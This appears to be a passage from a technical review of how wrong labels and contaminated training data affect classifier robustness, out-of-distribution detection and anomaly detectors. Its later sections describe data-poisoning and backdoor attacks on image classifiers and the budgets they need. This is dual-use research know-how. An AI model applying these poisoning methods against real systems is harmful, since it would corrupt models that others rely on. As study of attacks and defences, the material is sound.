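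In this example, one wrong label makes every input vulnerable to attack, however far away it is. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly shows that benign overfitting of noise makes adversarial risk grow very large even when the true model is robust. The question is still open for neural networks. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for a network with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of inputs and neurons.

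### Human errors do less harm here

Random label errors harm robustness nearly as much as deliberate ones. Paleka and Sanyal compare uniform label flips with a poisoner who can insert wrongly labelled points anywhere the data occur. If the poisoner causes a substantial adversarial risk, uniform flips at the same rate cause at least half as much, given a training set larger by a logarithmic factor and an attacker who can change inputs twice as much. The poisoner does best by placing points where data are dense, and random flips in a large enough sample land in most of those regions anyway.

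Label errors can do less harm to robustness when they are concentrated on rare inputs. Suppose half of all inputs belong to a few common kinds and half to many rare kinds, and annotators make mistakes only on the rare ones. Few inputs then lie close enough to a mislabelled training example for a small change to cause an error, and most rare kinds don't appear in the training set. Paleka and Sanyal prove that an interpolating classifier with very low adversarial risk can exist in such a case, whereas uniform errors at the same overall rate rule it out.

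One study trained ResNet-34 on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong. It also trained the network on the original labels and on labels with uniform random errors at the same rates. In each case, training continued until the network fitted every label. On both datasets, uniform errors left the network easier to fool than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an image when training omits it, so they tended to be unusual.

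Test accuracy showed the opposite pattern in the previous section, where human errors lowered ResNet-34's accuracy more than the same rate of artificial errors did. The two experiments used different artificial errors, but a ranking of noise types by lost accuracy doesn't carry over to robustness.

### Does adversarial training ignore wrong labels?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against altered inputs. At each step it searches for a small change to a training image that makes the network err, then trains the network on the altered image with the original label. To fit a wrong label, the network has to give the wrong answer throughout a ball around the image. If a correctly labelled image of the same class is close enough for the two balls to overlap, no classifier can fit both labels throughout their balls.

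Sanyal and colleagues found some clearly mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Ordinary networks reproduced these wrong labels, but networks trained with either of two adversarial methods reproduced none of them. In a controlled test, they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained network's predictions differed from 997 of the training labels, 994 of which were wrong.

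That is very precise, but it covers only a small part of the contamination. Randomly labelling 15% of the standard 60,000 training images would give about 8,100 of them wrong labels, so the adversarially trained network had still fitted roughly seven in eight of those.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the resistance depends on the algorithm. It compares the standard method, PGD-AT, with TRADES, which fits the labels on unaltered images and separately penalises predictions that change when the image does. The two perform similarly on true labels. When all the labels were random, PGD-AT failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, including altered ones. Networks evidently have the capacity to memorise a wrong label for an image and the ball around it. Most training images must also be far enough apart that balls with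 different labels don't overlap, since a network can't fit two labels at the same point.

When adversarial training resists fitting wrong labels, it also fails to fit some correct ones. A correctly labelled dog of a rare breed is much like an ordinary cat labelled "dog" in this respect, because both have labels that differ from those of similar images. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tended to misclassify unusual training images that ordinary networks had memorised, and then failed on similar test images. They consider this part of the reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered test images.

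### Poisoning a robustness guarantee

Some classifiers come with a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. Randomised smoothing provides one by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives the top class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the prediction is safe within a radius of

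(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% certifies a radius of 0.32, and a vote of 60% to 40% only 0.06. The formula remains valid however bad the training data were, but contamination can make the votes closer and the certified radius correspondingly small.

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to shrink the certified radius. They altered the training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class, ships, which make up about 10% of the data. They left the labels correct and limited the change to 0.03 per pixel, too little for a person to notice. They found the changes by repeatedly simulating the victim model's training and adjusting the pictures to make the radius smaller. The table gives their results for ships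 in the clean test set with σ = 0.25. Misclassified pictures count as having a radius of zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (training on noisy copies) | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER (maximising the certified radius) | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
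| SmoothAdv (adversarial training with noise) | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

At least with Gaussian augmentation, this attack lowers accuracy on ships as well as robustness, so an operator who checked accuracy class by class would notice it. The lost accuracy explains only part of the drop in average radius. Dividing the average radius by the accuracy gives the radius per correctly classified ship, which fell from about 0.61 to 0.22 with Gaussian augmentation. That classifier also became easier to fool with real attacks, with the average change needed falling from 1.75 to 0.13.

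Mehra and colleagues show why imperceptible changes are enough for a simple linear classifier. If the poisoner shifts all training examples of one class away from the other class by a distance c, the boundary moves c/2 in the same direction, as it did in the bell-curve example. Clean test examples of the shifted class stay where they were, so they are now c/2 closer to the boundary.

Attacking single images required altering less of the training data. Mehra and colleagues picked five test images of birds. For each one separately, they altered the 500 most similar bird images in the training set, 1% of the data, by up to 0.06 per pixel. The average certified radius of the five targets fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

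Robust training protects against poison optimised for ordinary training. When Mehra and colleagues altered the pictures this way, an ordinary network's accuracy on ships fell from 92.7% to 0.4%, while a network trained with Gaussian augmentation still reached 88%. But poison optimised against any of the three robust methods also worked against the other two.

### Telling unfamiliar inputs apart

A deployed classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detectors try to flag these inputs, often using a score computed from the trained classifier. The simplest score is the highest class probability, which is expected to be lower for inputs unlike the training data.

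Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured how label errors affect 20 of these detectors. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with human or web errors, and twelve with artificial errors. They used three random seeds and two stopping points for each combination, which gave 396 classifiers. They tested every detector on seven collections of unfamiliar images and used clean test labels. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

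With 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all models fell by over 5%. The table shows the best result for each of four detectors across all networks, seeds and stopping points, so typical results are lower.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% human errors | 9% uniform errors | 40% human errors | 40% uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.801 |
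| Energy (combines the raw scores of all classes) | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.774 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.841 |
| GRAM (correlations between features at several layers) | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.880 |

To explain the fall, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues looked separately at the familiar images the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the detector's AUROC splits exactly into

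AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect)

where each term on the right compares one group of familiar images with the unfamiliar ones. For the highest class probability, the median of the second AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. A blurred cat that might be a dog gets a low top probability, and so does a photograph of a satellite view, so the score can't tell a hard familiar image from a strange one. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 0.6 or more on this comparison.

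Suppose AUROC(correct) is 0.95 and AUROC(incorrect) is 0.5. When accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the overall AUROC drops from 0.93 to 0.86, even though the AUROC for each group stays the same. This is one reason accurate classifiers usually make better detectors.

Lower accuracy is probably not the main reason for the damage at 9% contamination. The five points of accuracy that ResNet-34 lost to human errors would by themselves lower the AUROC by only about 0.02. Label errors also change the scores themselves. With uniform errors, the network can't learn to lower its confidence only on certain images or classes, so its confidence falls across all familiar images and moves closer to its confidence on unfamiliar ones. Human errors cluster on certain classes and images, so the network can remain confident on the rest. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that uniform errors did the most harm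 to most detectors, although the different types of error led to comparable accuracy.

The detectors that performed best with noisy labels measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, so they depend less on the predicted class. One of them, GRAM, worked well with the ResNet18 network but was often worse than chance with the other two designs. Starting from a pretrained network did not solve the problem. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained such networks to recognise some bird species or aircraft models and tested them on others, more label noise again pushed the AUROC towards 0.5.

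### Good accuracy, poor detection

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that training methods designed for noisy labels are largely ineffective for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Many of these methods recover most of the lost accuracy, but they aim to correct the probabilities of the known classes, which does little to make the network represent unknown classes differently from known ones.

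*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods. On CIFAR-100 with uniform errors at a nominal rate of 50%, six of them reached similar accuracies on clean test images, roughly 75% to 79%. But when the unfamiliar images came from the closely related CIFAR-10, the AUROCs of these six ranged from 0.478, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.774. With very different images, such as house numbers and textures, they ranged from 0.566 to 0.761. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but a gap of about 0.3 between classifiers of similar accuracy is hard to attribute to chance.

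Label errors can make a classifier's mistakes harder to tell apart from unfamiliar inputs, even when it makes fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues found that training a method called DivideMix on noisy labels instead of clean ones could reduce the number of misclassified images while lowering the AUROC between those images and unfamiliar ones from about 0.71 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Nearly all the overlap between the two groups came from low-confidence mistakes, which made up 93% of misclassified images.

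More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a correlation of about 0.71 between the two measures across all the settings tested. On Food-101N, where the label errors come from the web, RRL was both the most accurate of the seven methods and the best at detecting unfamiliar images. However, it had the lowest AUROC of all the methods in the CIFAR-100 test.

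## How much contamination can a detector trained on normal data tolerate?

The detectors in the last section used scores from a classifier trained on labelled classes. A one-class detector has no such labels and treats an input as anomalous if it is unlike the training data, so an anomaly in the training data changes the standard for every later input. Some of these detectors fail when fewer than 1% of their training examples are anomalies, while others score almost the same at 9%.

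### Masking

Anomalies in the training set can make later anomalies of the same kind look normal. The usual name for this is masking.

For example, a detector might score each new input by its distance to the fifth-nearest training point. Of its 10,000 training points, 9,900 are normal and lie so close together that a normal input typically scores about 1. The operator flags every input that scores above 3. Anomalies come in ten kinds. Each kind lies about 20 units from the normal data and from the other kinds, and two anomalies of the same kind are at most 0.5 apart.

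If the training data were clean, the five training points nearest to a new anomaly would all be normal points about 20 units away, so the anomaly would score about 20 and the operator would catch it. But suppose the other 100 training points are ten anomalies of each kind. A new anomaly now has ten training points within 0.5 of it, so its score drops to 0.5 or less. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because normal inputs score about 1 and the operator would have to flag nearly all of them before reaching the anomaly. Since anomalies now score lower than nearly all normal inputs, the AUROC falls from about 1 to about 0.

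If the 100 training anomalies are instead all of different kinds, each far from everything else, a new anomaly may closely resemble one of them, but its fifth-nearest training point is still about 20 units away, so it still scores 20. The detector now misses almost no anomalies, whereas in the previous case it missed all of them at the same 1% contamination rate.

Accidental contamination usually falls between these extremes. The detector misses a kind of anomaly once the training set contains five examples of it. The table shows the expected share of kinds it misses if each anomaly in the training set is equally likely to be of any kind.

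| Anomalies among 10,000 training points | Ten kinds | A hundred kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.2%) | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 100 (1%) | 98% | 0.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 100% | 56% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 100% | 97% |

With ten kinds of anomaly, the detector goes from nearly intact to nearly useless as contamination rises from 0.2% to 1%. Using more neighbours would let it tolerate more contamination, since more anomalies of the same kind would have to enter the training set to do the same damage. But it would also cause false alarms on rare, legitimate inputs, which may have only a few similar examples in the training set too.

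The local outlier factor has a related weakness. It compares the density of training data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours, commonly 20 of them. Once a cluster of training anomalies has more than 20 members, the density around a new anomaly in it is about the same as around its neighbours, so the anomaly gets an ordinary score. This happens even when the cluster is sparse, because its members are compared only with one another. The distance-based detector misses clustered anomalies only when they lie about as close together as normal points do.

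### Detectors that rely on many points at once

An isolation forest detects anomalies without measuring distances. Each of its trees splits the data at random values of random features until every point is isolated. Anomalies tend to need fewer splits, so the forest gives a high score to inputs with a short average path through the trees.

In the version that Ozbek and colleagues tested on the water-treatment data, each of the 100 trees uses only 256 training points. If 10,000 training points include ten anomalies of one kind, about 77% of trees receive none of them and only about 3% receive two or more. A single anomaly does little harm, because a new one of that kind reaches the same spot in the tree after the same few cuts. Most trees therefore still isolate the new anomaly quickly. This protection weakens as a kind becomes more common. If one kind made up 10% of the training data, each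 tree would contain about 26 examples of it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training data vary most and describes each input using only those directions. The anomaly score measures the part of the input that this description leaves out. A kind of anomaly can escape detection only if it adds enough variance to get its own direction. A small share ε of points at distance D adds roughly εD² to the variance. Each of the ten kinds above adds 0.001 × 20² = 0.4, which is too little to matter if the normal data have a variance of 1 or more in each direction that the model keeps. A single kind making up 1% of the data would add 4 and might well get its own direction. Because distance is squared, a few very extreme points can do as much harm as many moderate ones. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors.

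An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. It works as a detector because it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. But training minimises the average error over all examples, so the network also learns to reconstruct any anomalies among them. In *Serial-OE*, a study of faulty machine sounds, Kuroyanagi, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that detectors trained to maximise the likelihood of their data have the same problem, because training also raises the likelihood of the anomalies.

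An autoencoder learns anomalies faster when they are more alike. Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, give an extreme example in which every anomaly is the same all-black picture. One copy in the training set could be enough to bring the reconstruction error on all of them to zero. They saw a similar effect in records of 1.3 million clinic visits, where the anomalies were visits with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney disease. These patients were in a similar state, and the AUROC of the deep detectors they compared with their own fell sharply when such records made up just 0.3% of the training data.

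Averaging over the whole training set seems to help a detector tolerate contamination, even when two detectors are otherwise nearly the same. *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) compares two methods that both draw spheres around randomly chosen training points. The first checks only whether a new text falls inside the spheres, so a sphere centred on a training anomaly can contain later anomalies. The second compares the text with an average over all the training points. On a collection of emails with 1% to 5% anomalies, the first method's AUROC declined gradually but stayed above 0.95, and the averaging method's was steadier.

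### Eleven detectors at a water-treatment testbed

The August 2026 study by Ozbek and colleagues is the broadest test of these differences. It uses data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. After cleaning, the data contain 449,919 readings of 44 sensors and controls, and 12.1% of the readings date from attacks. The researchers split the readings into a training pool (70%), a validation set (15%) and a test set (15%), and fitted the detectors only to the normal readings in the training pool.

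They then contaminated that part in three ways. Random injection adds attack readings drawn at random from the training pool. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. Feature noise adds no readings and instead slightly disturbs some of the normal ones. The four budgets, from 1% to 10%, gave contamination rates from 0.99% to 9.09% for the two kinds of injection, and the study took 429 runs in all. (They had also tried a twelfth detector, but it ranked attacks below normal readings even with clean training data.)

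The table gives the F1 score for attack readings, averaged over the seeds. The last column shows the largest fall among the twelve combinations of method and budget.

| Detector | What the score depends on | Clean F1 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detector | angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | crowding among 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth neighbour | 0.848 | 0.648 |
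| Sequence autoencoder (LSTM) | reconstruction of 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | distance to eight clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Robust covariance | distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class support vector machine | a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | reconstruction from the main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
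| Histograms | how rare each single value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | number of random cuts | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores also lost the most, and a budget of 1% was enough to reverse the ranking. Under random injection at that budget, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for nearest neighbours, from 0.874 to 0.305 for the angle-based detector and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the sequence autoencoder. Since 1% was the smallest budget, even smaller ones may well do damage. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to about 0.566 at a budget of 10%.

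In their worst settings, the three neighbour-based detectors had F1 scores between 0.200 and 0.216, below the 0.217 that a detector would get on this test set by flagging every reading. Each also missed more than about 70% of attack readings in at least one setting.

The isolation forest barely changed, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of attack readings, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor. An operator who is sure that the archive is clean would do better with the local outlier factor. PCA and the support vector machine look like the safer choice for everyone else, because both started above 0.81 and never fell below about 0.74. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Ozbek and colleagues chose the settings of the two autoencoders partly by how well they withstood similarity-targeted injection, and left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings.

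Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold for every contaminated model, using clean validation data in which the attacks were labelled, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the losses. Contamination must have worsened the ordering of the scores. Most operators have no labelled attacks for setting the threshold, so their detectors could lose even more performance.

Similarity-targeted injection did less harm at low budgets but severely harmed the neighbour-based detectors at 10%. The size of the attack pool may explain this. The training pool holds about 277,000 normal readings and 38,000 attack readings, so a 1% budget uses 2,767 attack readings, or 7% of those available. When chosen for closeness to the average normal reading, these probably come from a few kinds of attack and mask only those. A 10% budget uses 72% of the available attack readings, so it covers most kinds however the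 readings are chosen. Random injection covers many kinds even at low budgets.

Feature noise had little effect on any detector. Its standard deviation was only 0.15 times the sensor's, so the result doesn't apply to a sensor with a large or persistent fault.

### Did the way of splitting the data exaggerate the damage?

Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random for every detector except the sequence autoencoder. Readings taken moments apart are nearly identical, and a random split can put one in the training pool and the next in the test set. An attack reading injected into the training data may therefore come from the same attack that the detector has to find in the test set.

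The nearest-neighbour detector gives an idea of how close these matches are. To save computing time, it stored a random sample of 50,000 training readings. At a budget of 1%, about 495 of them would be attack readings, or one for every 110 attack readings in the whole data set. For a test reading taken during an attack, the fifth-nearest stored attack reading would typically be about 275 readings away in time. So the sample rarely included the readings just before and after a test reading, but it often included others from the same attack if the attack lasted long enough.

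The random split also inflates the clean score. The same sample contains about one in eight of all normal readings, so a normal test reading has five stored neighbours within about 20 readings of it. Normal readings therefore get very low anomaly scores, and attacks stand out. If the test data came from a later period, the nearest-neighbour detector's clean score would probably be lower and would fall less with contamination.

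The sequence autoencoder's fall from 0.881 to 0.440 is hard to interpret, even though its normal training data and test attacks kept their order in time. The normal training data came from the first part of the normal recording, and the test attacks came from the second half of the attack recording. But the attack readings injected into the training data came from the randomly split pool, which covers the whole attack recording, including the half used for testing. Because these readings were drawn at random, a training window of 30 of them also needn't match any real stretch of an attack.

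The random split is a fair test if the same attack is likely to come back, for example because a fault recurs or an intruder repeats a method that worked. It probably overstates the harm from contamination for new kinds of attack, because few examples in the archive closely resemble them. The isolation forest and PCA lost little on the same split, so the study is better evidence for the ranking of the detectors than for the size of the losses.

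### Tables with their natural share of anomalies

A second large comparison avoids this problem and uses AUROC. *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compares detectors on 47 tables of data from medicine, finance, network security and other fields. Prior-data fitted networks are neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables. Bershtman and Cohen trained each detector once on normal examples only and once on examples that included anomalies at the table's natural rate, which ranged from 0.03% to 39.9% and averaged about 12%.

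Bershtman and Cohen also found a fault in the benchmark's official software, which copies examples in the twelve smallest tables before splitting them. In the contaminated setting, an average of 88.5% of the test examples in those tables had an exact copy in the training set. Such a copy makes a normal test example look more normal and helps to mask an anomalous one, as neighbouring moments do in the water-treatment data. After they removed the copies, the neighbour-based detectors still lost the most. The table gives average AUROC over all 47 data sets and five seeds.

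| Detector | Clean training data | Natural contamination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.829 | 0.654 | −0.175 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 | −0.112 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.817 | 0.737 | −0.080 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.756 | 0.701 | −0.055 |
| PCA | 0.767 | 0.725 | −0.042 |
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 | −0.032 |
| Histograms | 0.774 | 0.744 | −0.030 |

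The order is similar to that in the water-treatment study, although the data, the measure and the kind of contamination differ. AUROC fell by 0.11 for nearest neighbours and 0.17 for the local outlier factor, but by only 0.03 for the isolation forest, which went from well behind nearest neighbours to slightly ahead.

These averages hide enormous differences between data sets, and the contamination rate does little to explain them.

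| Data set | Anomalies | Nearest neighbours | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud (card payments) | 0.17% | 0.921 → 0.958 | 0.939 → 0.957 | 0.893 → 0.944 |
| http (web connections) | 0.39% | 0.999 → 0.016 | 0.999 → 0.268 | 0.992 → 1.000 |
| optdigits (handwritten digits) | 2.9% | 0.995 → 0.399 | 0.997 → 0.563 | 0.839 → 0.754 |
| vowels (speech) | 3.4% | 0.981 → 0.970 | 0.971 → 0.934 | 0.788 → 0.700 |
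| satellite (images of land) | 31.6% | 0.877 → 0.673 | 0.850 → 0.545 | 0.813 → 0.700 |
| breastw (breast tumours) | 35.0% | 0.996 → 0.984 | 0.790 → 0.468 | 0.998 → 0.989 |

On *http*, the AUROC of nearest neighbours fell from almost perfect to 0.016 with only 0.39% contamination. Masking by tight clusters would produce an AUROC this far below 0.5. Bershtman and Cohen reduced the largest data sets to 10,000 examples and trained on 70% of them, so the training set would contain about 27 attacks. Their nearest-neighbour detector averages the distances to the 20 nearest training points, so 27 attacks are enough for all 20 neighbours of a test attack to be other attacks.

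On *fraud*, the same arithmetic gives only about 12 anomalies in the training set. At least eight of a fraud's 20 nearest points must therefore be normal, so the average distance stays large even if the frauds are very alike. The AUROC rose slightly, but the clean and contaminated models had different test sets, so the rise may not be meaningful.

The results for *breastw* are the most surprising, since nearest neighbours lost only about one point even though more than a third of the training examples are anomalies. This is probably because the malignant tumours differ from one another more than the benign ones do, so they remain far from their nearest neighbours even when those neighbours are also malignant. The local outlier factor, which measures only relative crowding, fell below chance.

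The isolation forest isn't always the safest choice. It lost about 11 points on *satellite* and about 9 on *vowels*, where nearest neighbours lost 1.

Bershtman and Cohen's own detector also uses nearest neighbours, but measures distance in the features of a pretrained network. Raising the number of neighbours from five to 50 increased its average AUROC from 0.769 to 0.797 with contaminated data and lowered it from 0.860 to 0.852 with clean data. This is the trade-off one would expect from masking. (With contaminated data the detector also gave isolated training points less weight, which provides some protection of its own.)

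In an older experiment, Tong and colleagues treated one handwritten digit at a time as normal and added random images of the other digits in steps, up to 10% of the training set.

| Detector | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.789 | 0.709 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.832 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.954 | 0.895 | 0.828 | 0.794 |
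| Isolation forest | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.822 |

Here the local outlier factor held up at 1% contamination but lost 17 points by 5%. There are about 6,000 training images of each digit, so 1% contamination means roughly seven images of each other digit, and 5% means about 35. If the detector used the common setting of 20 neighbours, masking would become possible between those two levels. The autoencoder, by contrast, lost four points by 1%.

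### Photographs of industrial products

Results for image inspection are less consistent. In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, Das and Bhuyan (2026) tested detectors on MVTec and VisA, two collections of photographs of industrial products and materials, some with defects. They contaminated the training images at nominal rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. The table gives the average AUROC for telling defective images from flawless ones. The paper's results table has no column for clean training data, so it shows how performance declines from 10% contamination onwards but not how much the detectors had already lost at 10%.

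| Detector | MVTec, 10% | MVTec, 15% | MVTec, 20% | VisA, 10% | VisA, 15% | VisA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.805 | 0.735 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| PaDiM | 0.694 | 0.582 | 0.497 | 0.711 | 0.632 | 0.554 |
| DestSeg | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Das and Bhuyan's method | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.929 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.874 |

PatchCore compares patches of a new image with the nearest patches in its memory, so masking could explain its decline. Chae and colleagues found that its rule for choosing which patches to keep strongly favours the rare contaminated ones, so its memory may also be more contaminated than the training set.

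PaDiM's results don't fit the pattern from tabular data. It fits a bell curve to the patches at each position in the image, so it relies on a summary of all the training images rather than a few neighbours. Yet its AUROC fell the most, and was only 0.196 on transistor images at 20% contamination. This may be because Das and Bhuyan made the bad images by adding strong random noise to defective images from the test set. The noise affects every patch, whereas an ordinary defect affects only a few. Extreme values can greatly shift the mean and spread that define PaDiM's bell curves, so a training set with 10% very noisy images could have distorted the curves at every position.

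It is also unclear whether Das and Bhuyan kept the original images in the test set after copying them into the training set. MVTec averages about 240 training images and 115 test images per product, so contaminating 20% of the training set takes around 50 defective images, which would be a large share of those available for testing. If the originals stayed, many test images had a noisy copy among the supposedly normal training images, and the figures overstate the harm that unrelated defects would do.

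The best results in the table come from Das and Bhuyan's method, which also learns from ten labelled defects per product. Contamination can still lower the performance of detectors that have labelled anomalies. Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SetAD*, gave eight detectors a few labelled anomalies and raised the contamination of the remaining data from 2% to as much as 20%. The area under the precision-recall curve fell for all of them, and most declined sharply on a collection of emails. Other methods need no labelled anomalies and clean the training data before fitting, as in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), or adjust the scores afterwards, as in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*.

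## How much data must a deliberate attacker control?

Most of the contamination discussed so far was accidental or random, but an attacker chooses the bad examples. The number needed depends mainly on what the attacker wants the trained classifier to do.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the answer for one chosen input without affecting the others. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier give a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which looks for proofs that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, treats preventing training from converging as a special case of an untargeted attack.

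Researchers measure the success of an untargeted attack by the fall in accuracy on clean test data. They measure a targeted attack by the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the chosen input the chosen wrong answer. They measure a backdoor by its attack success rate on triggered inputs, and report accuracy on clean inputs alongside it.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of data an attacker must control varies widely with the type of attack. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) cites an earlier untargeted attack that lowered accuracy by 5.54 points with an injection budget of 3%. The same budget lowered the accuracy of a small MNIST network by only 1.11 points. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), altering 1% of the training images produced the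 intended wrong answer in 79% of attempts on pictures of planes. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports that a standard backdoor attack with a contamination rate of 0.5% succeeded on 99.97% of triggered images, with 91.3% accuracy on clean images.

The untargeted attack needs fewer bad training images per error than the targeted one. It used somewhat over a thousand to lower accuracy by 5.54 points, which is 554 extra errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, whereas the targeted attack altered 500 images to cause a single error. Lowering accuracy still takes the most data in total, because the attacker must cause many errors on inputs whose correct answers are supported by many clean examples. A targeted attack has to overcome that support for only one input, and a backdoor meets hardly any because clean examples don't contain the trigger.

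### When can bad examples cancel the clean ones?

Lu and colleagues turned this resistance into a calculation. The attacker starts with a target, a particular set of weights w that training should produce. Training can settle at w only if the average gradient of the loss there is zero. With g for the average gradient on the clean examples, g_bad for the average on the bad ones and p for the injection budget, the condition is

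g + p·g_bad = 0

A target that misclassifies many clean examples usually has a large g, which pushes the weights away from w. The bad examples must together cancel this push in every direction, so each one has to push harder when there are fewer of them.

In logistic regression there is a limit to how hard one example can push along w itself. Let t be the score that w gives to an example's own label, positive if w classifies the example correctly. The component of its gradient along w is then −t/(1 + eᵗ). A bad example helps to hold w in place only if this is negative, so w must already classify it correctly. If t is close to zero, the component is small. If t is large, the loss is already almost zero and the example hardly pulls at all. The best value is about 1.28, where the component is −0.278. Taking the component of the whole condition along w therefore gives

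p ≥ max(⟨w, g⟩/0.278, 0)

where ⟨w, g⟩ multiplies matching entries of w and g and adds up the products. If ⟨w, g⟩ = 0.014, the minimum budget is 0.014/0.278, or about 5%. No set of bad examples below that budget can make w the result of training. At or above it, some set can, provided inputs may take any value. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, any budget is enough.

That last proviso matters a great deal. Suppose a classifier uses one measurement, which is +1 for every clean positive and −1 for every clean negative. A weight of −0.028 narrowly misclassifies every clean example, and its ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.014, so a budget of 5% could in principle reduce accuracy to zero. But the bad examples need a score of 1.28, and with such a small weight, their measurements must be about 46 times as far from zero as the clean ones. A target with an even smaller weight would have a lower threshold and need still more extreme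 examples. Each threshold applies to only one set of weights and doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

Least squares has no such threshold when it is used to predict numbers. Its loss is ½(y − t)², where t is now the prediction and y the label, and the gradient's component along w is t(t − y). An attacker who can use any number as a label can make this component as negative as needed, so even a tiny share of the data is enough. If the labels must be +1 or −1, as in classification, the component can't go below −0.25, and the same argument gives a threshold with 0.25 in place of 0.278.

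### How well did the threshold predict real attacks?

Lu and colleagues tested their threshold with an attack called Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the bad inputs until the two gradients nearly cancel. On a toy problem with two features, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the budget reached the threshold. For image classifiers, they first made a bad target by directly overwriting a trained model's weights. They then calculated the target's threshold and retrained from scratch on clean and bad images together.

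| Model and data | Accuracy lost by the target | Predicted budget | Loss at a 3% budget | Loss at the predicted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 69.7 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 19.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 20.0 |
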